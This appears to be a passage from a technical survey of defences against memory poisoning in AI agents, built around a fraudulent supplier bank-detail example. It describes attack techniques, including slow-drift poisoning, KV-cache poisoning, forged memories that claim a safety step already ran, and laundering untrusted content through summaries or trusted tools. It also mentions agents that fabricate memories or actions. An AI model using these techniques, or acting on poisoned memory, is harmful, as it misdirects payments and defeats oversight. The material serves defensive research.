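The 70.0% overstates how well the defence works, because the penalty also removed harmless entries that might have distracted the model. In the last test, no true evidence survived the ranking for any of the 120 questions. The agent mostly declined to answer, which is safer than answering wrongly but makes the memory almost useless. Honest suppliers also announce changes by email, so the same penalty would hide their notes from the purchasing assistant.

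Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work in a formula of this kind, but tested only two, so the conclusion depends largely on the arithmetic. The suggested replacement, which nobody has tested in Aegis, is a cap on how much of the retrieved text may come from untrusted channels.

Sunil and colleagues propose combining trust scores with temporal decay, which gives older memories less weight. In the supplier's case, the decay would favour the fraudulent update because it is newer.

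### Slow drift

A series of small changes can also pass a filter that judges each one separately. In an article republished by Stuff, a University of Regina researcher describes a study carried out with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary. They examined 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, each a sequence of steps by an agent with memory, covering four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Evaluations of individual steps could miss slow-drift and backdoor attacks until their effects appeared in later interactions.

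Some attacks also made the agent look more suspicious at one stage and less suspicious at the next before they succeeded, so a security team that clears an agent after a few steps that look normal may clear it too early. The article supports testing agents over long sequences, but it gives no detection rates and does not name the models, so it can't show how much such testing would catch.

A memory system can also change stored entries after a filter has approved them, by merging or condensing them. *MemoryDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that tracks planted content across sessions and accounts for these changes and for effects that accumulate.

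Another approach is to watch what the agent does. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) studied agents that look up an email's destination address through a visible memory call. For an attack to succeed, the agent had to make that call before sending the email. The order of calls would be of little help in detecting an attack on the purchasing assistant, which also looks up an account number before every legitimate payment.

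### How many alarms are correct

Even an accurate filter raises many false alarms when poisoned entries are rare. For example, if 100 of the 10,000 entries in a company's memory are poisoned, a filter that catches 95% of the poisoned entries and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones will flag 95 poisoned entries and 198 good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned entries | 95 | 5 | 100 |
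| Good entries | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All entries | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 flags, about a third, are correct. If the system deletes every entry the filter flags, it loses about two good entries for every poisoned one it removes. Five poisoned entries remain, and one may be enough to misdirect a payment.

These rates are generous. If the filter caught 75% of poisoned entries and wrongly flagged 45% of good ones, close to what *MAFIA* measured for A-MemGuard, it would flag 75 poisoned entries and 4,455 good ones, so about one flag in sixty would be correct. If the 100 poisoned entries were plain false statements like those Karunanidhi used, the filter might catch none, in which case every flag would be wrong.

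The false-alarm rate may also change when the company switches to a new model. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) notes that no existing defence guarantees a limit on false alarms that still holds after such a change. The paper proposes checking metadata as well as text, because several entries planted together may show a pattern in their metadata even if each text looks normal.

### What screening is still good for

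Screening is useful against recognisable attacks. Rules can keep passwords out of memory and catch some explicit instructions. Those in Aegis take tens of microseconds per entry, so a company can run them on every write. A model can then examine the entries that come from outside. In Gao and colleagues' tests, combining several defences reduced the attack success rate from 62.6% to 10.7% with almost no loss of correct answers, although that measure would miss any good entries the filters rejected if no test question depended on them.

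It is also worth keeping the result of a check. *MemGuard* (2026), a system unrelated to A-MemGuard, stores a verifier's ratings with each memory and reuses them when it retrieves, merges or archives memories. It outperformed the strongest earlier method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and a single round of filtering accounted for only part of the gain. The tests measured ordinary task performance, with no attacker.

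For the purchasing assistant, a filter can detect that a new note changes a supplier's bank details already on file. It can then keep both versions and prompt an employee to call the supplier before the next payment.

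## Detecting changes to stored memory

Cryptographic checks test whether a note's stored bytes have changed and, unlike content filters, don't evaluate its meaning. They help against an attacker who can access the store, such as a dishonest administrator or someone with a stolen database password.

### From a hash to a Merkle tree

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 32 bytes. Changing one digit of the account number gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. Anyone can compute a hash because it needs no key, so an attacker who edits the note can also replace a hash stored next to it. Detecting the edit then requires a copy of the original hash kept where the attacker can't write.

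A keyed authentication code, such as HMAC, mixes a secret key into the hash, so an attacker without the key can't produce a valid code for an edited entry. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends HMAC for sensitive memories. The system computes the code when it writes an entry, recomputes it when it reads the entry, and treats a mismatch as evidence of tampering. AWS's memory service also keeps an append-only history, but according to the guidance, this history alone would not reveal a record that someone modified outside the normal process. Anyone who can check a code holds the secret key and can also create codes, so a code can't prove which key holder wrote an entry.

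The writer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not create one. *MemLineage* gives each principal its own signing key, so a valid signature shows whose key signed the entry.

Codes and signatures on separate entries reveal edits but not deletions, because a deleted note leaves no signature to check. They also don't detect a replay, in which someone puts back an old version. Suppose the supplier really did change banks in May, and the assistant replaced its April note. If an attacker restores the April note with its April signature, the check passes because the signature is genuine. A version number inside the signed text helps only if the checker has the current number to compare it with.

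A hash chain links the entries in order:

*c*ᵢ = H(entryᵢ ‖ *c*ᵢ₋₁),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Editing, deleting or reordering entries in the middle changes every later value. But cutting entries off the end leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, and an attacker who rewrites everything can compute a new chain from the start. The checker therefore needs a trusted copy of the latest value, and to check one old entry against it, must recompute every link that follows.

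A Merkle tree makes that check much shorter. The system hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. With four entries whose hashes are *h*₁ to *h*₄, the root is

H( H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) ‖ H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄) ).

To check the third entry, a verifier computes *h*₃ from the entry itself. The store supplies two other hashes, *h*₄ and H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), which are called siblings. The verifier combines them with *h*₃ and compares the result with the root.

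A store with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries needs 20 rounds of pairing, so a proof for one entry contains 20 sibling hashes and the entry's position. With SHA-256, those hashes take 20 × 32 = 640 bytes, while a list of all the entry hashes would take about 33.6 million bytes. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof.

The same siblings can prove that a change affected nothing else. *Specular* (2022) uses this for the working memory of blockchain programs. The verifier checks the old content against the old root, then substitutes the new content, recomputes the root with the same siblings and compares the result with the new root. If the two roots match, only that location changed.

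| Method | Who can check it | Edit | Deletion | Reordering | Replay of an old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash stored beside each entry | Anyone | Accidental only | No | No | No |
| Authentication code on each entry | Holders of the secret key | Yes | No | No | No |
| Signature on each entry | Anyone with the public key | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hash chain | Anyone with the trusted latest value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if that value is current |
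| Merkle tree | Anyone with the trusted root | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if that root is current |

### Why the root must be trusted and current

An attacker who controls the store can build a second tree containing a false account number and supply a valid proof for it. The proof leads to a different root, so the verifier detects the false number only if the genuine root came from somewhere the attacker can't write to.

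Accepting an old root is nearly as dangerous as accepting a false one. If the verifier still accepts a root from April, an attacker can restore the whole April store with proofs that all check out. The verifier can guard against this by storing the last root it accepted and requiring proof that any new root extends it. MemLineage uses a log modelled on the public logs of website certificates, a design that supports such proofs. But a verifier that has been offline since April has no newer root stored, so it needs one from an independent source.

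A Merkle proof shows that a retrieved entry belongs to the store, but not that the search returned every relevant entry. An attacker who controls the search could hide the note with the supplier's old account, and the notes it did return would still pass verification. If the system ranks entries by a stored weight, the attacker might be able to hide the note by changing its weight, without altering the search software. Saidi therefore has the system sign changes to these weights, which affect how often the agent recalls an entry.

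### A valid signature on a false note

In the fraud, the assistant itself signs the false note and adds its hash to the tree. Three weeks later, the signature is still valid and the Merkle proof leads to the current root, so every check passes. A check would fail only if a clerk corrected the number directly in the database.

Integrity checks detect edits made directly to the memory store, but they miss false entries that an attacker persuades the agent to write. AWS's guidance lists catching poisoning attempts among the benefits of these checks without mentioning this limit.

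An agent with cryptographically proven memory can still hallucinate, whether that means stating something false or making something up. In the supplier note example, the agent states a wrong account number and has a valid proof for it. The agent can also make something up, because the proof covers only what is in the store, and the model writes its answer afterwards and can misread an intact note. Chao and colleagues' tests of LightMem show that this is a practical problem, since the model often answered wrongly even when it had been given the right update.

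If the agent has to cite an entry as proof of everything it claims to remember, a program can expose an invented memory by looking up the entry and finding that it doesn't exist.

### Receipts from the code that acts

Software can check an agent's claims about its actions in a similar way. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the program that runs the agent's tools creates a receipt for each call, with the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It authenticates the receipt with a key that the model can't access. If the model describes a search that never happened, it has no valid receipt to cite.

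The agent itself is a poor choice for this job because, as Figuera (2026) argues in *Notarized Agents*, a compromised or faulty agent that logs its own activity can leave out, alter or invent entries. Figuera proposes that the receiver of an action attest to it instead. For the purchasing assistant, the bank would confirm which payment order it received, so the company would not have to rely on the assistant's own log.

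*Proof-of-Execution Memory* applies receipts to an attack in which a forged memory states that a required safety step has already taken place. The attacker works through a compromised plugin that has permission to write to memory. The defence keeps a separate ledger that only the code carrying out the agent's actions can write to. When a safety step runs, this code adds an event with the authentication code

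*m*ᵢ = HMACₖ(*a*ᵢ ‖ *x*ᵢ ‖ *s*ᵢ ‖ *m*ᵢ₋₁),

where *a* is the action, *x* its subject, *s* the step number and *k* the secret key. Including the previous code makes the ledger a hash chain. If the agent proposes to skip a safety step, the system verifies the chain and looks for an event with the same action and subject. If it finds one, the agent may skip the step. Otherwise the system carries it out, whatever the memory contains.

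The experiment used three tasks, each with a safety step: validating a medical record's source before adding the record, verifying a claim before answering a question, and confirming with the user before completing a purchase. An attack counted as successful if the agent performed the safety step with clean memory but skipped it with the forged entries. The table shows results for forgeries reworded to avoid suspicious phrases, with 300 trials per model. The last column covers cases where the step had already taken place, so the agent was right to skip it.

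| Defence | Attack success: GPT-4o / GPT-4o-mini / Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Legitimate skips preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 99 / 44 | 99–100 |
| SENTINEL, a filter for suspicious wording | 99 / 99 / 43 | 66–67 |
| Removal of unusual entries | 85 / 85 / 43 | 100 |
| Signed entries | 99 / 99 / 44 | 98–100 |
| Always perform the step | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Proof-of-Execution Memory | 0 / 0 / 0 | 99–100 |

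The most informative result is that signing entries gave no protection, because the compromised plugin was an authorised writer and its forgeries carried valid signatures. The design overrides the agent whenever the ledger has no matching event, which almost guarantees the zeros in the last row, so they mainly confirm that the implementation works. The preprint's two authors also built their own versions of the rival defences, so the comparison needs to be repeated independently.

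Checks take longer as the ledger grows because each one verifies the whole chain again. A check took 0.145 milliseconds with 100 events, 1.46 with 1,000 and about 150 with 100,000, while one call to GPT-4o-mini took roughly 1,200. The abstract's figure of "only microseconds" therefore fits only small ledgers. All these measurements used a ledger held in working memory and exclude the time needed to save it durably.

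The ledger protects only the decisions that developers connect to it, so a forged memory that leads to some other harmful action still succeeds. An event also remains valid indefinitely unless the developers add an expiry rule. Suppose the purchasing assistant's safety step is a call to the supplier. If the ledger records the supplier as the subject, a call made last year about the old account would let the assistant skip the call about the new one, so the subject has to be the account number. The event also has no field for the outcome, so it would show that a call took place, but not whether the supplier confirmed the account.

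### Moving memory between agents

A company that changes its AI provider may want to take its assistant's memory along. Ravindran (2026), in *Portable Agent Memory*, proposes a signed export format for this. The identifier of each entry is a hash of its content, and that content includes the identifiers of the entries it derives from. A summary thus points to the exact versions of its sources, and changing a source breaks the link. The receiving system takes these steps:

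1. It recomputes the hash of every entry and compares it with the entry's identifier.
2. It checks that every source an entry refers to is present and that the references don't run in circles.
3. It computes a root hash over all the memory components and checks the operator's signature on it.

Ravindran made 1,000 changes to single fields and 500 to source references, and verification detected all of them. In theory, verification should detect every such change, so the tests show that the software works. Checking the hashes of a 127-entry export took 4.1 milliseconds. The receiver must still get the operator's public key from a trusted source, because an attacker can sign a forged export with their own key.

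The verification steps do not check for replay. The signature covers the memory components but not the export's creation date, so someone could give last year's export a new date and the signature would still be valid. This would restore last year's account numbers. The sender could prevent this by signing a sequence number together with the root and telling the receiver separately which number to expect.

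The format also neutralises text that looks like instructions before the new model reads it. It stopped all 200 known injection patterns that Ravindran tested. But a false account number in an ordinary sentence matches no such pattern, so the new assistant would still receive it.

### State that is not readable text

Some of what an agent carries forward isn't text at all. In cached model state, the numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) depend on everything the model read earlier. If it reads passage *R*₂ after passage *R*₁, the cached state for *R*₂ differs from the state it would compute for *R*₂ alone:

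C(*R*₂ after *R*₁) ≠ C(*R*₂ alone).

A system may delete *R*₁, keep *R*₂ and its cache, and reuse both for later questions. Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026) show in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* that an attacker can exploit this. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on science questions and two sets of programming tasks. For every combination of model and task set, the original cache led to the attacker's chosen result more often than a cache recomputed from the same visible text. Attacks succeeded in 40–79% of cases when prepared for the exact question, and in 16–46% when the system retrieved stored reasoning for new questions.

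The visible text already contained the attacker's target, so the cache strengthened an influence that was already partly visible. On the science questions, models also sometimes chose the target answer with no cache. Still, a prompt injection detector that read only the retained text flagged just 1% of it. Zhu and colleagues did not test other detectors or larger models.

The effect doesn't require an attacker. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) studies decisions that depend on one changeable field, such as an order's status. The model stores its conclusion from the field, such as that it should deny a request, in the cached numbers for later tokens such as punctuation marks and line breaks. The cached numbers for the field itself barely affect the decision. A system that corrected an account number only at its own position in the cache might therefore leave the old conclusion intact.

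Other designs compress the whole history into a fixed-size block of numbers. Lin and colleagues describe MemT-1.0, which updates a matrix at each step without changing the model's learned parameters. An experimental model in *Constant-Memory Recall* (2026) has two 64 × 64 matrices that take up 32,768 bytes, however much text it has read. Anyone can detect a change by hashing those bytes, but no particular byte holds the supplier's account number. Lin and colleagues note that to correct one fact, an auditor would need evidence linking particular updates to what the model later recalls.

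*RPMem* (2026), which carries such a state from session to session, makes part of this link explicit. Each update keeps a fraction *z* of the old state and fills the rest with the new session's contribution *q*. After *T* sessions, the weight of session *i* is

*w*ᵢ = (1 − *z*ᵢ) × *z*ᵢ₊₁ × … × *z*ₜ, with *t* = *T*,

except that the first session has no factor (1 − *z*₁). If *z* is 0.9 at the second session and 0.8 at the third, the three sessions have weights of 0.72, 0.08 and 0.20. In the real system each number in the state has its own *z*, so a session can dominate some numbers and be nearly absent from others. The weights show how much of a session's contribution remains, but not whether it caused a particular payment.

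An auditor of such state would have to record:

- a hash of the saved state and the numerical precision in which the system saved it;
- everything the model read or wrote while building the state, including reasoning it later discarded;
- the exact version of the model that built the state and of the one that used it;
- the order of the updates and, in a design like RPMem, each session's contribution and its values of *z*;
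- which saved state the agent loaded for each decision.

Precision belongs on the list because, in experiments that Lin and colleagues cite, compressing the cache changed which requests a model refused but barely affected its general ability to predict text. With these records, an auditor could rebuild the state and compare the agent's decisions under both versions. Comparing hashes might fail for harmless reasons, since different processors can round the same calculation differently.

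### What hardware attestation adds

All these checks assume that the attacker can't get the signing key or replace the program that uses it, but the server's operator can often do both. *VET Your Agent* (2025) points out that whoever hosts an agent can tamper with its model, inputs and outputs. It accepts evidence from trusted hardware as one way to authenticate the agent's outputs.

Trusted hardware runs a program in a protected area of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. To produce an attestation, the processor hashes the program's code and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A company could use the attestation to confirm that the published version of a memory service holds the signing key and applies the updates. It would then no longer have to trust the server's administrator, but it would have to trust the manufacturer and the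 chip's resistance to attack. The service would still accept and sign the false supplier note, since the assistant has permission to write it.

Attestation of the code also doesn't guarantee that the data are current. When the protected program restarts, it usually has to load its saved state from an ordinary disk, and the administrator could supply an old copy. To detect this, the program needs a counter that nobody can turn back, or a root published elsewhere. *AQUAREUM* (2020), a design for a ledger run by a single operator, takes the second approach. A client fetches the last published root, and the operator must then prove that the client's record is in a version that extends it. The protected hardware performs each update, so the operator can't quietly return to a version that the client has already seen replaced.

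## Limiting what a memory can authorise by where it came from

A content filter can't tell whether the supplier's new account number is correct, and a valid signature shows only that the assistant wrote the note. A system can restrict how the note is used without determining whether the number is correct. It records that the number came from an outside email, and it doesn't use information from such a source to direct a payment until someone with authority has approved it.

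### Labels that follow data

The general method is information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s. Every piece of data carries a label, the label follows the data through each computation, and rules limit what data with that label may cause. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual integrity scheme, in which data is labelled trusted or untrusted. A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted, so a payment order that combines an amount typed by the employee with an account number from an email is untrusted. Separate labels protect confidentiality by listing who may read the data.

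This is difficult with language models because anything in the context window may influence anything the model writes. Strictly speaking, everything an agent produces after reading even one email is therefore untrusted. The strictest defence in *Trojan Hippo*, the study of emails that leave dormant instructions in memory, applied this rule, so the assistant could not read an email and answer it in the same session.

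CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) avoids the problem by splitting the work between two models, as Simon Willison proposed in 2023. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) summarises it, a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program in restricted Python, which an interpreter runs. When the program needs a value from an email, a quarantined model extracts it and the interpreter stores it in a variable, so instructions in the email can't reach the planner. Each variable carries a record of its sources and permitted readers. Before every tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their records, then allows or denies the call. If the employee asks the assistant to pay the invoice in an email, a hostile sentence in that email can't add a step to the plan, and the policy can refuse a payee that came from the email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that even restricted Python keeps features,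 such as dynamic typing, that make it hard to guarantee where information flows.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that tracks labels while the agent runs and hides selected tool results from the planner. The paper reports a "modest loss in utility" on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing agents against prompt injection.

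These designs protect the path from a request to an action within a single session, but the supplier fraud carries over from one session to another. According to *MemLineage*, FIDES does not keep its labels when an agent writes a derived entry to memory, so when the employee later asks for the payment, nothing marks the account number as coming from outside.

### Carrying the label into the next session

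Besides signing its entries, MemLineage records which earlier entries each new one derives from. Every entry has a level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and each link from a parent entry *p* to a new entry *c* has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how strongly the parent influenced it. The new entry's level is

level(*c*) = max over all parents *p* of [*w*(*p*, *c*) > τ] × level(*p*),

where the bracket equals 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The supplier email has level 3. If it influenced the note with a weight of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.3, the note also has level 3, and so does any later summary that depends on the note strongly enough. By induction, the untrusted level survives along any chain of summaries in which every link exceeds the threshold. Before a sensitive tool call, a gate checks the levels of the memories that justify it.

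The guarantee depends on how accurate the weights are. The simplest method gives a weight of 1 to everything the agent had retrieved when it wrote the entry, which never drops an untrusted label but marks many harmless entries as untrusted. A second model can estimate the influence more finely, but its estimates may shrink over repeated summaries. If they start at 0.9 and shrink by a factor of 0.7 each time, the fifth link weighs 0.216, which is below the threshold of 0.3. An entry with no parent above the threshold counts as trusted, so an attacker who can get the judging model to give low scores can remove the untrusted label. *MemLineage* acknowledges this risk and lets operators reverse the default, though this causes more false alarms.

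When the gate finds an untrusted ancestor, it can refuse the call, ask the user, remove the untrusted text and let the agent try again, or substitute a value from a trusted source. In a small test with a live model and six attacks on a banking assistant, the undefended agent carried out one attack and completed two of the six legitimate tasks. With substitution, it carried out no attacks and completed five tasks. However, the trusted values came from the benchmark's answers, which stood in for records such as a bank's invoices. The purchasing assistant's trusted record would probably hold the supplier's old account. Substituting it would prevent the fraud, but if the supplier really had changed banks, the payment would go to the old account.

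### Three ways to launder a memory

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that links between entries are themselves something an attacker can manipulate. He calls his alternative TMA-NM, short for "Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable". It stores each memory as a tuple

(content, origin, scope, time of writing, action class).

Each memory entry's origin is the user, a trusted tool, the agent or an untrusted external source. A monitoring program outside the model sets the origin from the channel the content arrived through, never from the content itself. The origin determines the entry's action class. Entries from the user or a trusted tool may drive an action, while the agent's own notes may only inform one. Untrusted entries may do neither on their own authority, but they can still appear in an ordinary answer with their origin shown.

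Laundering means making untrusted content appear trusted. Louck identifies three ways to do it:

- **Self-summarisation.** The agent rewrites a web page or email in its own words, and the result looks like its own note.
- **Trusted-tool echo.** The agent passes the content to a trusted tool, which returns it as part of its output.
- **Manufactured corroboration.** The attacker plants several copies, so that a system that counts agreement finds a consensus.

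He then defines the weakness that all three exploit. Let D be a defence that assigns each memory a label in the order untrusted < agent < trusted, and let L be any sequence of laundering steps. D is malleable if there is a memory *x* for which

D(L(*x*)) > D(*x*).

Laundering raises a memory's label without approval from the user or any genuinely trusted source. A defence is non-malleable if no laundering sequence can raise the label of any memory. A filter that accepts fluent, harmless-looking notes is malleable because the agent can rewrite a crude instruction as such a note.

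Under TMA-NM, a note derived from untrusted content stays untrusted however it is worded, so an agent can't make content trusted by summarising it. The monitor also marks a tool's output as untrusted if any argument or memory passed into the call was untrusted, without trying to track data inside the tool. Corroboration must come independently from at least two trusted principals, so copies don't count.

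### The payment, step by step

Suppose the assistant has retrieved the note and proposes to pay the new account. TMA-NM decides as follows:

1. It takes the value that matters for security from the proposed call. Here, that is the account number.
2. It collects the retrieved untrusted memories that push this value. If there are none, it allows the payment.
3. Otherwise, it collects the independent trusted principals that vouch for the value. If there are at least two, it raises the status of the untrusted memories and allows the payment.
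4. If there are fewer than two, it looks for a fresh authorisation from the user for this exact action. If it finds one, it uses it up and allows the payment.
5. In all other cases, it denies the payment.

The authorisation in step 4 is a single-use token that contains the tool's name, the value, the amount, the time and a random number. If anything changes the account number after the employee approves it, the token no longer matches.

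| Situation | Independent trusted sources for the number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant uses the old account from the company's supplier register | Not needed, since no untrusted memory pushes the number | Payment goes ahead |
| The number comes from the fraudulent email | 0 | Employee must approve, or no payment |
| The fraudster sends four more emails with the same number | 0 | Employee must approve, or no payment |
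| The supplier really has moved, and only the register has the new number | 1 | Employee must approve, or no payment |
| The supplier really has moved, and the register and the bank both confirm it | 2 | Payment goes ahead |

The last row depends on the two sources being independent. Louck requires separate cryptographic identities, separate administrative domains and no shared upstream source. But if a clerk copied the number from the fraudulent email into the register, the register would still count as a trusted source for it, and checking administrative domains would be unlikely to reveal where the clerk got it.

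### How far the theorems and tests go

Louck modelled the process of writing, retrieving and acting in TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely, and used a program called TLC to examine every state the model can reach. The security condition is that no untrusted memory causes a consequential action without two independent trusted sources or a fresh authorisation. He states three results:

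- **T1.** A gate that decides from content, or from a link that depends on content, violates the condition. TLC found a violation in three steps, in which the attacker's content enters memory, the agent paraphrases it, and the agent acts on it.
- **T2.** If the monitor does not fix the origin at the time of writing, the model again reaches a violation.
- **T3.** A gate that ties authority to origin, and raises it only through two independent trusted sources or a fresh authorisation, satisfies the condition in all 3,270 reachable states.

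The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. Louck also had TLC start from every state that satisfies a stronger condition, including states the system never reaches, and confirm that no single step breaks the condition. He then argues by hand that the result does not depend on the number of slots or sessions. A fully mechanical proof for memories of any size remains to be done.

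He also built a benchmark and tested five types of defence on eight models. The table gives pooled results, with laundering averaged over the three methods. The last column is the share of legitimate actions that the system carried out without asking anyone, even though they rested on a single untrusted source. A lower share is safer.

| Defence | Direct attack succeeds (%) | Laundering succeeds (%) | Corroborated actions allowed (%) | Uncorroborated actions allowed without asking (%) |
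|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Trust scores based on content | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Links between entries, in the style of MemLineage | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Labels within a session, in the style of CaMeL and FIDES | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

One author designed both the defence and the benchmark, and wrote the rules that represent the rival defences. Those rules account for much of what the table shows. The rule for CaMeL and FIDES treats everything in memory as clean, so its results match the undefended agent's exactly. They are little evidence of how CaMeL would perform if it kept its labels in storage. The rule for MemLineage loses its link when the agent paraphrases. But in MemLineage's simplest setting, which its own main test used, the link depends on what the agent had retrieved, not on the wording, so a paraphrase should not break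 it.

TMA-NM's zeros also follow largely from its design, because a fixed rule makes the decision and the models determine only whether the agent attempts the harmful action. The tests do show that the rule need not block useful work. Agents completed 96% of tasks, but this fell to 77% when Louck removed the route through corroboration, although attacks still failed. He also rebuilt four published attacks, including the one in *Trojan Hippo*, and TMA-NM blocked all 1,152 attempts while the agents completed as many harmless tasks as they did without TMA-NM. In a test on Mem0, which rewrites what it stores, the labels survived because the monitor keeps them in its own record.

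These guarantees depend on the origin labels being correct. If an attacker controls a trusted tool, the monitor labels the attacker's content as trusted. Requiring two sources limits the damage. In a test on three models, no attack succeeded with only one compromised source. With two independent compromised sources, 67% of attacks succeeded until Louck raised the requirement to three sources.

It can also be hard to tell which memory a value came from. Most of the benchmark avoids this problem because each test case fixes the origin. One supporting study traced values by comparing text, and Louck concedes that an attacker could evade this by disguising the value. Tracing may also fail when an attack is split into fragments. If the model assembles an account number from several harmless-looking notes in its context window, the monitor may not connect the number with any of them.

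### Keeping untrusted memory out of sight

TMA-NM lets the model read untrusted memories and checks what it then tries to do. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Stony Brook University and AWS AI Labs, prevents the model that calls tools from reading them. Like CaMeL, PerMIT has two models. A protected model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined reader can search untrusted memory but has no tools. Instead of an untrusted text, the protected model receives an opaque handle, a reference such as "item 3" that it can pass to a tool but can't use to read the text.

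Everything the user types is trusted, but pasted text and everything from a tool are untrusted. The protected model works with memory through seven operations.

| Operation | What it does | What the protected model gets back |
|---|---|---|
| write | Stores a note the model has composed | An acknowledgement |
| recall | Fetches a stored item | The text if the item is trusted, otherwise a handle |
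| fill | Has the reader find a value in untrusted memory | A handle |
| crystallize | Has the reader write a structured summary, which stays untrusted | A handle |
| display | Shows an item to the user | An acknowledgement |
| confirm | Asks for approval of an exact value for a named tool, or for the model to read | The decision, and after approval a readable copy |
| evict | Deletes an item | An acknowledgement |

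When the assistant fetches the email in the supplier fraud example, PerMIT stores it as untrusted and returns a handle. Any summary the reader makes of it is also untrusted. Three weeks later, the employee types a request to pay the invoice. The protected model uses fill to look for the account number and receives another handle. The model would receive the same handle if the search had found nothing, so it can't infer anything about the contents. It then calls the payment tool with the handle as the payee.

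This triggers the confirmation gate, where a person or a verifier must approve an exact value before the agent may use it. The employee sees the account number, the name of the payment tool, the original request, and a statement that the number is untrusted and came from a tool. Claims about the source, such as the sender's name, appear in a separate area marked as unverified. If the employee rejects the number, no payment takes place. If the employee accepts it, PerMIT makes an approved copy for use with the payment tool, leaves the untrusted original unchanged, and sends the payment to exactly the account number it displayed.

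### What PerMIT proves

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems. One of them, Action Integrity, states that every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either a value the user typed or one the same user approved, character for character, for that tool. A fraudster therefore can't slip an account number into a payment without the number appearing at the approval gate.

Reasoning Integrity concerns the agent's behaviour more broadly. Take two runs of the system, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that start from the same trusted state, with the same typed input, the same random choices and the same schedule. Their untrusted memories may differ in any way. Then

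DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂),

where DT is the display transcript, the full record of what the gate showed and what the user decided, and Beh is the sequence of the protected model's operations, tool calls and replies. If one run has a hostile email in memory and the other a harmless one, but the gate shows the same things and gets the same decisions in both, the agent does the same things in both. Any influence the hostile email has on the agent must therefore leave a trace in the transcript, where an auditor can find it. The theorem does not show that the agent's reasoning is right, and it leaves out what an attacker might learn or cause through timing.

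A proof of this length can contain mistakes that readers miss, so Jiang and colleagues used Lean 4, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, to check the core of the proof for a single user. The check holds for runs of any length and any behaviour of the protected model. They prove several other parts only on paper, including the full treatment of batches of values and everything about memory shared between users. Lean also can't establish that a company's software behaves like the mathematical model, or that the approver decides well. Jiang and colleagues offer the proof files only on request but promise to release them on publication.

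### Results on simulated email attacks

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT with the simulated email assistant and the attacks from *Trojan Hippo*, using different approvers at the gate. The table shows usefulness and attack success for four models. Usefulness is the harmonic mean over seven kinds of task, so it is zero if the agent fails completely at any one.

| Memory and defence | Claude Sonnet 4.6: useful / attacked (%) | GLM-5 (%) | Kimi-K2.5 (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) |
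|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searchable index, no defence | 82 / 0 | 67 / 10 | 54 / 80 | 99 / 20 |
| Index, sending blocked after untrusted reading | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Index, model audits each retrieved entry | 53 / 0 | 64 / 5 | 55 / 0 | 91 / 0 |
| PerMIT, gate approves everything | 96 / 0 | 91 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 86 / 0 |
| PerMIT, approver is always right | 96 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 86 / 0 |
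| PerMIT, agent's own model approves | 90 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 89 / 0 | 79 / 0 |
| PerMIT, small model (Qwen-3.5-4B) approves | 77 / 0 | 78 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 80 / 0 |

With a good approver, PerMIT kept far more of the assistant's abilities than blocking did. PerMIT's gains over the undefended index come partly from its reader, which searches memory differently, so they don't show that a gate improves an agent. For GPT-5.4, a simple auditing model stopped every attack with a smaller loss of usefulness, but it offers no guarantee.

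Attacks rarely succeeded even in the row where the gate approves everything, which suggests that the reader often returned something harmless before the gate had to decide. The approving models thus had few attacks to catch, so the absence of successful attacks against them is weak evidence that they would catch a clever one. The samples also appear to be small. With 20 cases per model, a true success rate of 10% would produce no successes about 12% of the time. Jiang and colleagues did not search for attacks tailored to the approving models and list this as an open question.

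### Approvals that many users share

PerMIT can also pool approvals. Each approval is a signed decision about an exact text for a particular tool, so the system can count how many people have approved an entry. After a set number, the entry becomes "community-confirmed", and later users no longer have to approve it. If someone rejects it, the count stops and the next users who need the entry act as a panel. In the main configuration, ten approvals confirm an entry. On a panel of up to 31 users, 20 acceptances clear the entry and 12 rejections remove it.

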